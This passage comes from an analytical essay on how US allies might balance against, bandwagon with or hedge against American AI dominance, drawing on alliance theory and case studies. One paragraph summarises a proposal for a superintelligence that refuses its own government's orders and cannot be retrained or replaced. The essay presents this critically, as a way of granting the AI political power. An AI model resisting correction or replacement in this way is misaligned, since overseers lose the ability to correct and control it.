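The conclusion, however, applies to states that want to match the leader, and an ally may only want to survive being cut off. Paul similarly notes that states with nuclear weapons often do not need full parity to balance. France never had nearly as many warheads as the Soviet Union. For AI, an ally would need a model good enough to keep hospitals and tax offices running, not necessarily the best one available. So there may be two thresholds, one for parity and one for a usable fallback. The lead may already be too large for allies to reach parity, while a middling government that can get the chips could still build a fallback.

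### Does an AI leader resemble a land power or a sea power?

The contrast that Levy and Thompson found between land and sea powers may also help to predict how states will treat an AI leader. Their fuller explanation, quoted in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), is based on what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, seize territory, depose a government and impose a new political system. A navy mostly protects trade. The leading sea power is usually also the leading economic power, so other states may want to join it for access to its markets or for help against a nearby army. They may resent its terms of trade, but far less than they would resent an invasion. In 1915, the writer Norman Angell gave the same explanation for why the world feared German militarism more than British sea power.

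In most respects, an AI leader looks more like a sea power than a land power. It makes its money from customers abroad and doesn't need to occupy their land. It also provides something they want and cannot easily make. Levy and Thompson add that sea powers threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. By analogy, the strongest opposition to American AI should come from China, which wants to sell AI to the same countries, while those countries should object much less.

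But states did combine against Britain when it used its navy to interfere with their trade. In 1780, while Britain was stopping neutral ships to keep supplies from its enemies, Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a League of Armed Neutrality to protect their shipping, and other states joined later. They wanted only to trade without British interference, not to destroy British power. A second league, formed in 1800, collapsed within months after a British fleet attacked Copenhagen and the Russian tsar was murdered. Cutting off access to frontier AI resembles this interference and might provoke a similar response, one that is limited in its aims and easy to break up.

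The leader resembles a sea power less as AI becomes part of government. Levy and Thompson say that states care most about their territory and their constitutions. A foreign model cannot occupy territory, but if it drafts a country's laws, advises its ministers and answers its voters' questions, whoever controls it may be able to influence the country's politics from inside, which a navy cannot do. Allies that give AI such a role would have more reason to treat the leader as they once treated land powers, even without an invasion. They would probably need evidence that the leader had used this influence, though, and such evidence might be hard to find.

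### Who would pay for a joint frontier model?

A group of allies might still decide to build a frontier model together. Suppose, using invented figures, that five of them could build it for $50 billion and that it would be worth $16 billion to each. Each pays $10 billion and comes out $6 billion ahead. Now the leading state offers a deal worth $8 billion to any ally that drops out. The first to accept gains $2 billion by leaving. The remaining four must then pay $12.5 billion each, which leaves them only $3.5 billion ahead and makes the leader's offer more attractive. If a second ally leaves, the other three would have to pay nearly $17 billion each, more than the model is worth to them, and the project ends. The leader's deal no longer has to be better than the project, so it offers those three a deal worth only $3 billion.

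The five allies together end up with $25 billion instead of $30 billion, although each made a sensible choice at every step. The two that left early did well because the project existed when they negotiated. An ally can therefore profit from joining a coalition it plans to abandon, and the others know this.

The result depends on whether the leader keeps its word. If it could cut the early deals to $3 billion once the project had collapsed, an ally that saw this coming would compare $3 billion with $6 billion and stay in the coalition. This is the power-shift problem again, because the leader has the least reason to keep its promise after the coalition that made it necessary has gone. A leader with a reputation for fair dealing can break up a coalition cheaply, but one that has already used cut-offs as leverage may find that allies no longer accept its offers. Walt also expects coercion to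 bring allies together, though for a different reason.

Galileo's members solved part of this problem. Companies were supposed to share the cost, but their consortium collapsed in 2007, and the EU then paid from its common budget. A member could not stop paying for Galileo without leaving the EU. Outsiders can use the open signal for free, but only authorised users can use the encrypted one, and Britain lost access to it after Brexit. A joint AI project could similarly deny its model to states that did not pay. But it would be harder to stop those states from benefiting if the leader lowered its prices to compete.

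AI models become outdated much faster than satellites, which can work for more than a decade. The members of a joint AI project would have to pay for a new model every year or so, and the leader could make them a new offer each time. The members would also have to agree on where to keep the chips and the weights. A Polish ministry that moved from an American model to one in a French data centre would still depend on a foreign supplier, though it might trust the French more, or have more say over them through the EU.

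Liu thinks complete self-reliance in AI is unachievable and proposes smaller coalitions in which each country contributes what it already does well. Her example is the optical technology used with advanced AI chips, which involves the French company Soitec, Tower Semiconductor in Israel, Sivers Semiconductors in Sweden and the American company Lumentum. Such a group doesn't need an enormous joint budget, because the companies already sell their products. But one of the four is American, which is an obvious flaw if the group is meant to be a check on the United States. The coalition would also have leverage only if its members were willing to withhold their goods together, and each would lose sales by doing so and could defect simply by filling an order.

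For these reasons, allies are unlikely to build a joint rival to the best American models unless the United States has treated several of them badly at about the same time. More of them will probably pay for fallbacks that they can run alone. Joint projects are likely to last longer when they have a common budget and when the product ages slowly, as a power supply or a shared dataset does. The first allies to leave a joint project will probably be those to which the United States can offer the most, including any that need its protection from a neighbour. Soft balancing through rules and joint statements is likely to be common because it requires little sacrifice, which also makes it poor evidence of how far an ally will go.

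If Waltz is right, allies will spend more on independence as the American lead grows. Wohlforth's argument implies that they will give up once the lead is large enough. They could also stop trying to match the frontier but spend more on models that would keep working after a cut-off. In that case, Wohlforth would be right that allies stop seeking parity, and Layne would be right that they still want independence.

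## Bandwagoning as yielding to danger or joining for gain

An ally that cannot balance, or sees no reason to, may side with the leading state instead. Scholars call this bandwagoning but disagree about what the word means. Walt uses it for giving in to a danger, while Schweller uses it for joining the likely winner in the hope of gain. An ally that signs an AI agreement with Washington could be doing either, and its motive affects how long the agreement is likely to last.

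Kenneth Waltz brought "bandwagoning" into alliance theory in 1979, using it to mean joining the stronger coalition. Walt narrowed the term to fit his own theory, defining it in his 1987 book as "alignment with the source of danger". He later added that the exchange is unequal, because the weaker state makes concessions that the dominant state does not match, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates conduct it would otherwise call illegitimate. On this definition, a state bandwagons only under pressure, though the pressure can be unspoken.

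In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller first objects that Walt's use of "bandwagoning" departs from ordinary English. People who climb on a bandwagon are joining something that looks successful, usually by choice, whereas Walt describes something closer to capitulation. Schweller also doesn't regard balancing and bandwagoning as opposites. A state balances to avoid losing what it has, which always requires great sacrifice, and it bandwagons to get something it lacks, which usually requires little. It therefore needs a threat to balance but not to bandwagon.

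The same event can count as bandwagoning under one definition and balancing under the other. In 1991 a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Schweller calls this bandwagoning because so many states joined a side that was bound to win. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, attributes the coalition to a shared fear of Iraq, which makes it balancing.

### Could Walt have found bandwagoning for profit?

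Walt's finding that states rarely bandwagon rests mostly on cases from the Middle East and southwest Asia. Schweller points out that every state Walt studied there faced an external threat throughout the period. Walt asked whether each state aligned with the threatening state or against it, so his sample could not include an unthreatened state that joined the stronger side for a share of the gains. Schweller borrows an analogy from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, who noted that nearly everyone in a burning house runs for the exit. Their behavior in the fire reveals little about what they would do on an ordinary day. A harder test of Walt's claim would be whether a state in no immediate danger still balances.

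Walt can reasonably reply that *The Origins of Alliances* presents how states respond to threats as one of its central issues, so Schweller is partly faulting him for omitting a question the book did not set out to answer. But Walt also claimed in 1989 that balancing "predominates in international politics", and evidence from threatened states alone cannot support a claim that broad.

Walt named two motives for bandwagoning, to avoid attack and to share the spoils of victory. His examples included Italy's declaration of war on France in 1940 and the Soviet Union's on Japan in 1945. Schweller answers that neither government was mainly seeking safety, so the examples don't fit Walt's own definition. Walt could also point to his finding, which Schweller accepts, that foreign aid had little effect on alignment. But aid to a frightened government is a rather different inducement from a share in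 a conquest.

Schweller's own evidence also has a gap. He collects cases of profitable bandwagoning from five centuries of mostly European wars, but he doesn't count the states that refused similar offers. His cases therefore show that states bandwagon for profit, and that Walt's method would miss it, but not how often it happens. Schweller says only that he believes bandwagoning is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest, and he thinks it is misleading to ask whether balancing is even more common.

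### Four kinds of bandwagoning

In what Schweller calls jackal bandwagoning, a state with ambitions of its own follows a stronger state that is overturning the existing order, much as jackals follow a lion to its kill. Hungary did this in the late 1930s. It had lost about two-thirds of its territory after the First World War, and Hitler helped it recover some. After the Munich agreement of 1938, German and Italian arbitrators made Czechoslovakia give Hungary a broad strip of land. Hungary joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact in February 1939, took the rest of the province of Ruthenia in March and left the League of Nations in April. But German troops occupied Hungary in March 1944, when its government was looking for a way out of the war.

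Piling on happens when the outcome of a war is already clear. Turkey wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War, but it declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February 1945. The Allies had decided that only countries that had entered the war by 1 March could attend the founding conference of the United Nations. Schweller counts this as bandwagoning even though he writes that the Allies coerced Turkey, and it is hard to see how that differs from the capitulation he wanted to exclude.

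States may also join a side because they think it represents the future. Schweller's example is the developing countries that turned to communism during the Cold War, believing they could profit by it as the Soviet Union and China had. He adds that Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, won over more countries than Soviet military pressure ever could. This is the closest his article comes to describing an alignment caused by a technical achievement, but it is more a suggestion than a finding, since he names no country that changed sides because of Sputnik.

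In contagion, which American presidents called the domino effect, an outside event sets off a chain of others among closely linked countries. After Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization reached their accord in 1993, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were reportedly seeking their own settlements. Schweller, writing a few months later, thought a bandwagon had started. Jordan signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1994, but Syria and Lebanon did not do so in that decade.

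Schweller argues that rewards attract followers better than force, since a state that joins unwillingly will leave at the first opportunity. In 1670 Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory for helping him attack the Dutch. Charles joined the war in 1672 but made peace in 1674, after Parliament refused to keep funding it, so willing followers can also leave early.

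### The balance-of-interests scale

To work out which states will bandwagon, Schweller compares what a state will pay to gain more with what it will pay to keep what it has. Call the first cost x and the second y. The state's interest is then

n = x − y

If n is negative, the state is a status-quo state, which mainly wants to keep what it has; if n is positive, it is a revisionist state, which mainly wants to gain more. Schweller places four types of state along this line and names them after animals. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

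| Type | x (to gain more) | y (to keep what it has) | n | What Schweller expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Balances, or leaves the work to others |
| Lamb | 1 | 1 | 0 | Appeases, follows the trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | 9 | 7 | +2 | Joins a stronger state for a share of the gains |
| Wolf | 10 | 1 | +9 | Takes great risks to expand |

Lions are satisfied great powers, which usually built the existing order and have the most to lose from its collapse. Wolves do not bandwagon, because they are the states that others bandwagon with. Jackals follow wolves, but they will also follow a lion that is about to win. Lambs are usually weak or divided states, though Schweller counts France in the 1930s as a lamb despite its large army. Some lambs join the stronger side, while others stay out of the quarrel and hope the aggressor will exhaust itself before reaching them.

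Schweller's scale subtracts what a state would sacrifice to keep what it has (y) from what it would sacrifice to gain more (x). The result, n, shows which of the two is larger but not how large either is. Two imaginary American allies scoring (1,1) and (8,8) would both have n = 0, which is where Schweller places lambs, but only the first is really a lamb. It would spend little on new data centres and make little effort to keep control of the digital services it already has. The second would sacrifice a great deal for both aims, and might take every American chip on offer while building a system of its own that nobody could switch off. A state scoring (2,1) even comes out slightly revisionist, although it would sacrifice almost nothing for either aim. Keeping both scores would fix this problem.

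### When the spoils are chips and data centres

An ally that joins the United States for AI gets chips, data centres, access to models and perhaps faster growth. Leicht argues in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that most advanced economies other than the United States and China can share in AI-driven growth only if they find a niche, and that their share of the benefits depends on compute and foreign policy. The Gulf states, which made large chip and data-centre deals with the United States, are the obvious candidates for this kind of bandwagoning.

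AI rewards need not be taken from another country. Hungary gained land from Czechoslovakia, but an ally can gain a data centre without depriving its neighbour, although a chip shortage may mean that the neighbour has to wait. A government that would never join a war of conquest can therefore bandwagon for AI without guilt. For such an ally, x measures how much it wants growth and technology, and a high x does not imply that it wants another country's land.

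The rewards are also easier to take back. The historian Roy Douglas, whom Schweller quotes, observed that Stalin's gains from his pact with Hitler gave him strength to resist Hitler later. An ally cannot use rented access to an American model this way, because the United States can withdraw it during a dispute in which the ally would need it. A data centre on the ally's territory is somewhat better, but the chips will age, and the ally may need permission to replace them.

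AI also blurs the distinction between a reward and a threat. Suppose the United States offers a country 100,000 advanced chips a year if it removes Chinese equipment from its networks. If the country could not buy such chips before, the offer is a reward, and accepting it is bandwagoning in Schweller's sense. If the country had been buying them freely until a new American rule required a licence, the same condition is a threat to cut off its supply, and accepting looks more like bandwagoning in Walt's sense. An analyst cannot distinguish these cases by reading the signed agreement alone, and must also find out what the country had before and what it expected to keep.

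Even an ally that wants AI for its safety may not be yielding to the United States. Leicht notes that middle powers will depend on foreign models to defend themselves against AI-powered threats. An ally that moves closer to the United States to protect its banks from hackers is responding to the threat from the hackers, not from the United States. If a foreign government is behind the hackers, Walt would call this balancing against that government.

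### Is the United States a revisionist state?

Schweller expects satisfied states to join whichever coalition defends the existing order, even when that coalition is the stronger one, and dissatisfied states to join a rising revisionist state. His predictions therefore depend on what the United States wants to do with its lead.

Analysts disagree about whether the United States is a status-quo or a revisionist power. Engelsberg Ideas' *The status quo powers strike back*, published as Donald Trump's second term began, described it as a status-quo power counter-attacking against revisionist ones. A year later, Fulcrum's *Questioning the Question* argued from Southeast Asia that recent American actions should make people who warn only about China think again. Walt cites Trump's wish to annex Greenland, his talk of making Canada the 51st state and his seizure of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás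 Maduro. Danish military intelligence warned in December 2025 that the United States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies. Van Jackson, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, thinks the United States has been both revisionist and status-quo since the 1970s, sometimes at the same time.

A state can like its own position but dislike the international rules. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power*, criticise Schweller's single scale for not showing what a revisionist state is dissatisfied with. They use two scales instead, one for the distribution of military power and one for the rest of the international order, such as its institutions, norms and economic rules. A status-quo state is content with both, and a revolutionary state is content with neither. A reformist state accepts the distribution of power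 but wants to change the order, while a positionalist state wants more power within the existing order.

Cooley and colleagues judged that the United States under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term was closest to reformist. It liked being the strongest military power but was dissatisfied with some of the institutions and rules it had helped create. They wrote before Trump demanded Greenland in his second term. But they treat forcible annexation since the Second World War as a challenge to the international order, so those demands would make the United States a more extreme reformist without moving it into another category.

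AI could make a leading state revolutionary, which Cooley and colleagues define as dissatisfied with both the distribution of power and the rules of the international order. A government that tries to turn a lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage is trying to change the distribution of power, even if it already has the largest share. If it is also rewriting the rules, it fits the definition. "Revolutionary" seems too strong a word for a country that has mostly been demanding better terms from an order it still leads, but an ally that takes talk of superintelligence seriously might reasonably worry that the word will come to apply.

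The answer matters most to allies that are satisfied with the present order. Cooley and colleagues suggest that when a hegemon turns against its own order, states that liked the order may build up their own forces or rely less on the hegemon for security. An ally seeking gain would have much less reason to object if the United States did this, and the policy could attract it, as long as the United States looked likely to win and was willing to share the gains.

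### Forethought's case for helping the United States win

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion* (Davidson, 2026) makes the most direct argument for joining the United States in return for a share of its AI. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself very quickly. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published the paper. Davidson addresses it mainly to liberal democracies with some influence over AI, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He thinks they should help the United States outpace China and, in exchange, insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology.

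He assumes that American companies, under American jurisdiction, will probably build superintelligence, and that other countries will then fall far behind. He imagines the United States producing 99% of the world's output. The plan doesn't require such a large lead, since an ally could badly want access even if the lead were modest. A very large lead would hurt the plan, because the United States would have less reason to honour a bargain with countries it no longer needed.

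Davidson also assumes that access would be enough to keep these countries prosperous. He argues that AI is worth little without factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, they may capture only a small part of the value their models help create. This is plausible as long as there is competition, but less so if the US government decides which companies may sell abroad and on what terms, or if American robots start to replace foreign factories.

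Next, the United States must need the allies' help. Davidson says it is unclear whether the United States or China will reach superintelligence first, which is in tension with his premise that American companies probably will. If the United States is comfortably ahead, it needs less help. But a good part of its lead depends on Taiwanese chips, South Korean memory, and European and Japanese equipment, so it needs the countries that supply them whether or not the race is close. This gives Taiwan and South Korea much more bargaining power than it gives a country whose main contribution would be diplomatic support.

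The allies also need another country they could turn to. Forethought argues that China is the only real alternative, and that the allies should be willing to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States refuses them adequate access. Davidson admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today. The threat to switch is probably least credible from Taiwan, which has the most valuable thing to withhold but relies on the United States for protection against China. It would be more believable from Europe, but China cannot yet supply many AI chips, and American export rules apply to some of the equipment Europe makes. One commenter on Davidson's draft worried that encouraging allies to play both sides would lead to chaos.

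A state that offers its help to whichever side offers the most is closer to what Schweller calls a kingmaker than to a jackal. A kingmaker decides the contest by choosing a side, and it demands something in return. Few of the allies that depend on the United States can do that on their own, and if they bargain separately, the United States can play them off against one another.

### What if the United States reneges?

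The plan depends on the United States keeping its side of the bargain after the allies have kept theirs. Suppose, with invented figures, that allied chips and equipment are worth $100 billion a year to the United States, and that sharing its best AI costs it $40 billion a year in lost advantage. The United States gains $60 billion a year, so it has no reason to cheat. Then AI helps American factories replace most of what the allies supply, and the allied goods are worth only $30 billion a year. The United States now loses $10 billion a year on the bargain and would do better to end it.

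An ally can protect itself by trading in instalments, for example by supplying each year's chips only in return for that year's access. This works only while the United States wants the next shipment. An ally that makes its concessions up front, perhaps by permanently cutting its ties with China or moving its best factories to America, loses even that protection.

Forethought recognises the problem and suggests several ways to lock in the deal. Allies could build data centres with American companies, or invest in those companies, in return for guaranteed access. They could also use so much American AI that the companies would lose heavily by cutting them off. These arrangements give the companies a reason to keep serving the ally, but the US government may overrule the companies. Heavy use also makes a cut-off more damaging, and probably increases the damage more for the ally than for a supplier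 with customers everywhere.

A more drastic idea is to let the allies install kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. The United States would have to give foreign governments the means to wreck some of its most valuable property. The allies would have to use the switches against a nuclear power they depended on for defence, and doing so would not restore their access.

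If all this fails, Davidson wants superintelligence itself to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. He acknowledges that this refusal would be binding only if the United States couldn't retrain or replace the AI, which amounts to permanently giving the AI military and political power. He also acknowledges that outsiders would find the commitment extremely hard to verify. Davidson's edited version suggests a two-year commitment instead, which might last until the allies' position in the chip supply chain gave them more leverage. That seems easier to accept, but it postpones the question of what happens when the commitment ends.

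Allies have some recent reason to expect trouble from bandwagoning. Walt writes that Trump has reneged even on agreements he negotiated himself. EU leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal in July 2025, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine, but by January 2026 Trump was threatening tariffs on European states that opposed his plans for Greenland. Walt concludes that nobody can accommodate a predator that treats every concession as an invitation to demand more. His conclusion counts equally against joining out of fear and joining for profit.

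Allies can break their promises too. Japan and South Korea obtained lower tariffs by promising large investments in the United States, but Walt notes that the payments will be spread over many years and may never arrive in full. A government that signs dozens of bargains will struggle to check whether its partners are keeping them. An ally that expects the United States to cheat may therefore sign anyway, take the chips that come early and be slow to keep its own promises.

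### Which allies should join, and when

Schweller expects bandwagoning when the international system is in flux, either because the old order is collapsing or because someone is imposing a new one. Rapid progress in AI, under an American government that is renegotiating its alliances, could meet both conditions. His theory implies that the allies that most want what AI offers will join first, and that they will do so before the United States has threatened them. Others should follow as the American lead grows and they see the early joiners prosper, whereas Waltz would expect them to grow more wary. Satisfied allies should join only if they believe the United States is protecting an order that suits them, and those that joined for profit should gradually leave if the rewards stop or another supplier offers more.

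Walt expects fewer bandwagoners than Schweller does, and he expects them to be weak or isolated states that give way under pressure and concede more than they receive. Schweller would be wrong about AI if ambitious allies turned down generous American offers that came without threats, or accepted only after the United States threatened to take away access they already had.

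## Hedging as insurance against rivals and against the protector

An ally that wants American AI but doubts American promises can accept access while preparing to lose it, a strategy scholars call hedging.

The term "hedging" comes from finance. A wheat farmer who agrees in spring to sell half the harvest at a fixed price will miss out on some income if prices rise, but will survive if they collapse. In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, the political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik compares governments to farmers and fund managers, who also have to act when the stakes are high and the future is unclear.

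International relations scholars began to use the term "hedging" around 2000 to describe Southeast Asia, as Figiaconi recounts in *Choosing not to choose* (2025). The United States had guaranteed the region's order for decades, and China looked likely to catch up. Most governments there kept a similar distance from both because they feared siding with the wrong one. Neither balancing nor bandwagoning described this well. Researchers have since found hedging in the Gulf, Eastern Europe and South Asia, but they haven't agreed on how to define it.

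### Three definitions of hedging

In 2008 Kuik described hedging as a mix of two kinds of policy that work against each other. Some seek gains from a rising power, mostly through trade and friendly diplomacy, while others protect the state in case that power turns hostile, for instance through military ties with another country. He now defines a hedger as a state that signals it is not taking sides, spreads its economic and strategic ties widely, and offsets one policy with another, perhaps by deferring to China on one issue and defying it on another.

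*Reassessing hedging* (2015), by Darren Lim and Zack Cooper, argues that definitions of this kind include too much. A state can trade with China and still depend on the United States for its defence without giving up any security. The paper therefore excludes activities that don't put a state's security at risk. It defines hedging as sending signals that leave it unclear how far a state shares a great power's security interests. Such signals are risky because a great power may do less for a country that might not support it.

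Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, argue that states balance against threats and hedge against risks. A threat comes from a particular country that seems to have both the means and the intention to do harm now. A risk is a possible harm, and its seriousness depends on how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Haacke and Ciorciari do not count seeking profit as part of hedging. They also exclude diversification alone, since a hedge is aimed at a specific danger. They distinguish hedging from what Schweller calls underbalancing, in which a government sees a threat clearly but does too little about it.

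Nobody can measure such risks objectively, so each government has to decide which ones to take seriously. Two allies may depend equally on American AI, yet only one may consider that dependence dangerous enough to hedge against.

Whether Australia counts as a hedger depends on the definition. It is a treaty ally of the United States, and China is its largest trading partner. It is a hedger if any mixture of profit and protection counts as hedging, and Korolev notes in *When Hedging Fails* (2025) that several scholars have studied it as one. Kuik classifies it as balancing because it has sided with the United States against China. Under Lim and Cooper's definition, the trade would be irrelevant, and Australia would be hedging only if it left real doubt about its alignment, for instance over whether it would help defend Taiwan. Under Haacke and Ciorciari's definition, it could balance against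 a Chinese threat and also hedge against the risk that the United States will abandon it.

### When states hedge, and how

Kuik (2026) argues in *Theorizing Hedging* that structural conditions, which no single government controls, largely explain when a state starts or stops hedging, while domestic factors explain why states hedge in different ways. In his study of defence white papers, he examines whether a government sees a direct and immediate threat and whether it has a suitable patron it can rely on. A state with an obvious enemy and a dependable protector has good reason to balance, but uncertainty about either makes hedging more attractive. He has long argued that rulers choose the kind of hedge that helps them justify their hold on power at home.

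Malaysia and Vietnam are harder for the theory to explain. Both have disputes with China in the South China Sea and still hedge, while Australia has no claim there and balances. All three face the same rivalry between the United States and China, so the rivalry alone cannot explain why they respond differently. Much of the difference must come from how each government perceives China and the United States, and those perceptions depend partly on domestic politics. The two halves of the theory therefore overlap more than they first appear to.

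No American ally knows how long the American lead in AI will last or what a later president will do with it. If Kuik is right, many of them should start to hedge at about the same time but buy different things. A government that owes its popularity to economic growth might look for a second foreign supplier. One that was elected on a promise of national independence might pay for a national model even if it is worse than foreign ones.

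### Why some hedges fail

Korolev counts a hedge as successful if the state keeps its territory and its autonomy. He explains success and failure with three variables:

- Structural uncertainty is high when the great powers' strength is unclear and they are not yet competing hard for military partners in the region. As their rivalry intensifies, uncertainty falls and they press smaller states to choose.
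- Protective options are the partners or institutions that would help a state in a crisis. They matter little in calm times and a great deal once the rivalry intensifies.
- Geopolitical prudence is the leaders' ability to judge the other two correctly, and above all to avoid relying on protection that does not exist.

He applies these to five countries, including Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili (2004–2013) and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych (2010–2014).

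| State | Structural uncertainty | Protective option | Leaders' judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Absent | Unavailable | Imprudent | Failure: lost territory and autonomy |
| Ukraine | Absent | Unavailable | Imprudent | Failure: lost territory and autonomy |
| Philippines | Disappearing | Available: alliance with the United States | Prudent | Partial success: less autonomy, worse dispute with China |
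| Vietnam | Disappearing | Unknown: many partners, no binding promises | Prudent | Success: kept its autonomy, but the dispute with China worsened |
| Malaysia | Disappearing | Unknown: partners but no alliance | Prudent | Success: kept its autonomy and contained the dispute |

Before the war of 2008, Georgia's leaders thought the Russian army was too backward to carry out the kind of invasion it did, and they acted as if the United States would defend them. The Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, but President Rodrigo Duterte openly doubted that the United States would fight for his country, and he improved relations with China and Russia. In 2019 the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, confirmed that the treaty covered attacks on Philippine forces in the South China Sea. Duterte's successor then opened four more military camps to American troops,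 and the country moved from hedging towards balancing.

Korolev calls his study a series of plausibility probes, and five cases can do little more than make a theory plausible. His coding of leaders as prudent or imprudent matches the outcomes almost perfectly, which is suspicious because it is easy to call leaders prudent once their policy has worked. He concedes that some might consider Duterte's diplomacy clumsy or reckless but still codes it as prudent. Georgia may not have been hedging at all, since its government was openly trying to join NATO. Russia was also willing to invade its neighbours, whereas China did not invade any of the three Southeast Asian states. That difference might explain the results regardless of the leaders' judgement.

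Even so, an ally could easily make Georgia's mistake with AI. A government may believe it has a fallback because it has a copy of an open-weight model on a server. If nobody has tried to run the tax system on that model, the government doesn't know whether the fallback would work.

### Why great powers sometimes tolerate a hedger

Korolev expects the room for hedging to shrink as rivalry grows. Simón and Figiaconi (2024), in *Better safe than sorry*, argue that this may not apply to states whose location or capabilities could tip the outcome of a great-power war. A great power that tries to win over such a state risks driving it to the other side, which would be disastrous, so both rivals settle for keeping it neutral. The established power tries to show that it will stay in the region, and the rising power that it means no harm.

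Before 1914 the Netherlands, which lies between Germany and Britain, refused to side with either. When the chief of the Dutch general staff asked which country he should prepare to fight, his government gave no answer. German planners wanted the Dutch neutral because neutrality would protect the flank of an army marching on France and let Germany import food through Dutch ports during a British blockade. Britain might have preferred an ally, but the diplomat Eyre Crowe argued in 1912 that Germany would overrun the Netherlands as soon as it gave up its neutrality. Both countries courted the Dutch and largely respected their neutrality during the war, though Germany mined a disputed estuary and in 1917 forced the Dutch to let its supply trains through.

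Singapore overlooks the Strait of Malacca, through which nearly 80% of China's imported crude oil passed in 2016. The United States sells Singapore advanced weapons and rotates ships and aircraft through the country, without asking for a permanent base. China holds joint exercises with Singapore and has upgraded the two countries' trade agreement. In November 2016 China seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan, but returned them two months later.

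These two cases show that accommodation can happen, but not how common it is. Belgium was also neutral, but it lay on an even more important route, and Germany invaded it in 1914. In 1940 Germany invaded the Netherlands too. A great power seems to leave a hedger alone only while it gains more from the hedger's neutrality than it would from taking control.

Simón and Figiaconi leave open whether technology protects a state as well as location does. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. The United States has not accepted Dutch neutrality on these machines and has pressed the Dutch government for years to keep them out of China. The Netherlands is a NATO member and so not a hedger in their sense, but its case suggests that great powers are less careful about pressing a state over its technology than over its location, perhaps because they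 can push for one export restriction at a time with little risk of war.

### Can an ally hedge against its own protector?

Many definitions would rule this out. Figiaconi regards hedging as a kind of neutrality and reports that most articles now use the term only for states without alliances. Simón and Figiaconi require a hedger to keep its security ties with both rivals about equally close. By these standards, Poland and Japan cannot hedge, and neither can a Gulf state that clearly prefers American protection.

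Other scholars are less strict and accept that allies can hedge. Kuik's definition requires a state not to take sides, yet he counts Hungary, Qatar, Thailand, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as American allies that hedge. Korolev thinks that a state in an alliance can hedge until the great powers confront each other openly. For Haacke and Ciorciari, the risks that states hedge against include those of relying on a stronger partner, such as abandonment, entrapment and dependence. Castillo and Downes, whom Figiaconi cites, define hedging as a weaker ally acting on its own to reduce the danger that its protector will abandon it, which means that only allies can hedge.

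The strict definitions suit the cases scholars devised them for, in which Southeast Asian governments were unsure which of two great powers to stand with. An ally that runs its hospitals on American AI may have no such doubt but still worry that the United States will cut it off or demand too much for access. Keeping a spare model for that reason isn't balancing, because the ally has not identified the United States as a threat, and it isn't bandwagoning or neutrality either. A definition of hedging that excludes allies therefore leaves this fairly ordinary precaution without a name.

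Asking which risk a policy hedges against is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole state is a hedger. Poland could balance against Russia with American help while hedging against the United States with its own data centres. This resembles leash-slipping, but a leash-slipping state wants to run its own foreign policy, whereas a hedger would be happy never to use its fallback. Lim and Cooper's insistence that hedging involves sacrifice is still worth keeping, because an ally that gives up nothing has not insured itself.

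Some allies instead respond to the fear of abandonment by drawing closer to their protector. The United States Studies Centre's *America's Asian alliances will survive Trump* argues that Asian allies are making themselves indispensable to American strategy. Japan, for example, is working to link its new joint military headquarters with an upgraded American one. This gives the United States more reason to stay, but it makes entrapment more likely and does little to stop the United States from demanding better terms.

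A hedge may also offend the protector. Kuik thinks governments almost never use the word because announcing a hedge would signal distrust. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Under the draft, governments cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The draft does not name China, so it could also apply to a joint project among allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings advises allies to present their own projects as a way to make supply chains more resilient, which is the kind of unannounced hedging Kuik describes.

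### What an AI hedge contains

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty," in which a country keeps alternatives at the most important layers of the AI supply chain and accepts dependence at the others, since almost no country could supply every layer itself. In practice, an AI hedge has five main parts.

A US order against foreign users in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for everyone, because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A ministry that also had a contract with another supplier could have switched. But a second American supplier protects an ally only against trouble with one company, because the US government could give both the same order.

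**Open-weight models** would keep working after such an order, but they lag behind the frontier, and the ally would have to accept a Chinese developer if it wanted the best of them.

A backup model is useless without chips to run it on. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings notes that this leaves it exposed to American rules despite its Japanese data and engineering. Brookings suggests that allies jointly buy reserves of chips, design their own chips for running models, and make more use of small specialised models. Reserves would give allies time, though stored chips lose value quickly.

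A ministry has to be able to move its records, and the software built around them, to another system. Brookings warns that this becomes harder as data accumulates in a supplier's own formats. Governments could use their buying power to make portability a condition of purchase. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services.

The ministry would need skilled staff to install the spare model, secure it and adapt it to the ministry's work. Officials who have only used one company's product will struggle to do this in an emergency, so they would need to practise beforehand.

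The parts of a hedge depend on one another, so the weakest part limits how much protection the hedge provides. Brookings would concentrate hedging on services where control matters more than price, such as hospitals, electricity grids, water, railways and telecommunications. An ally can depend entirely on American AI for less critical services, such as a tourist office's chatbot.

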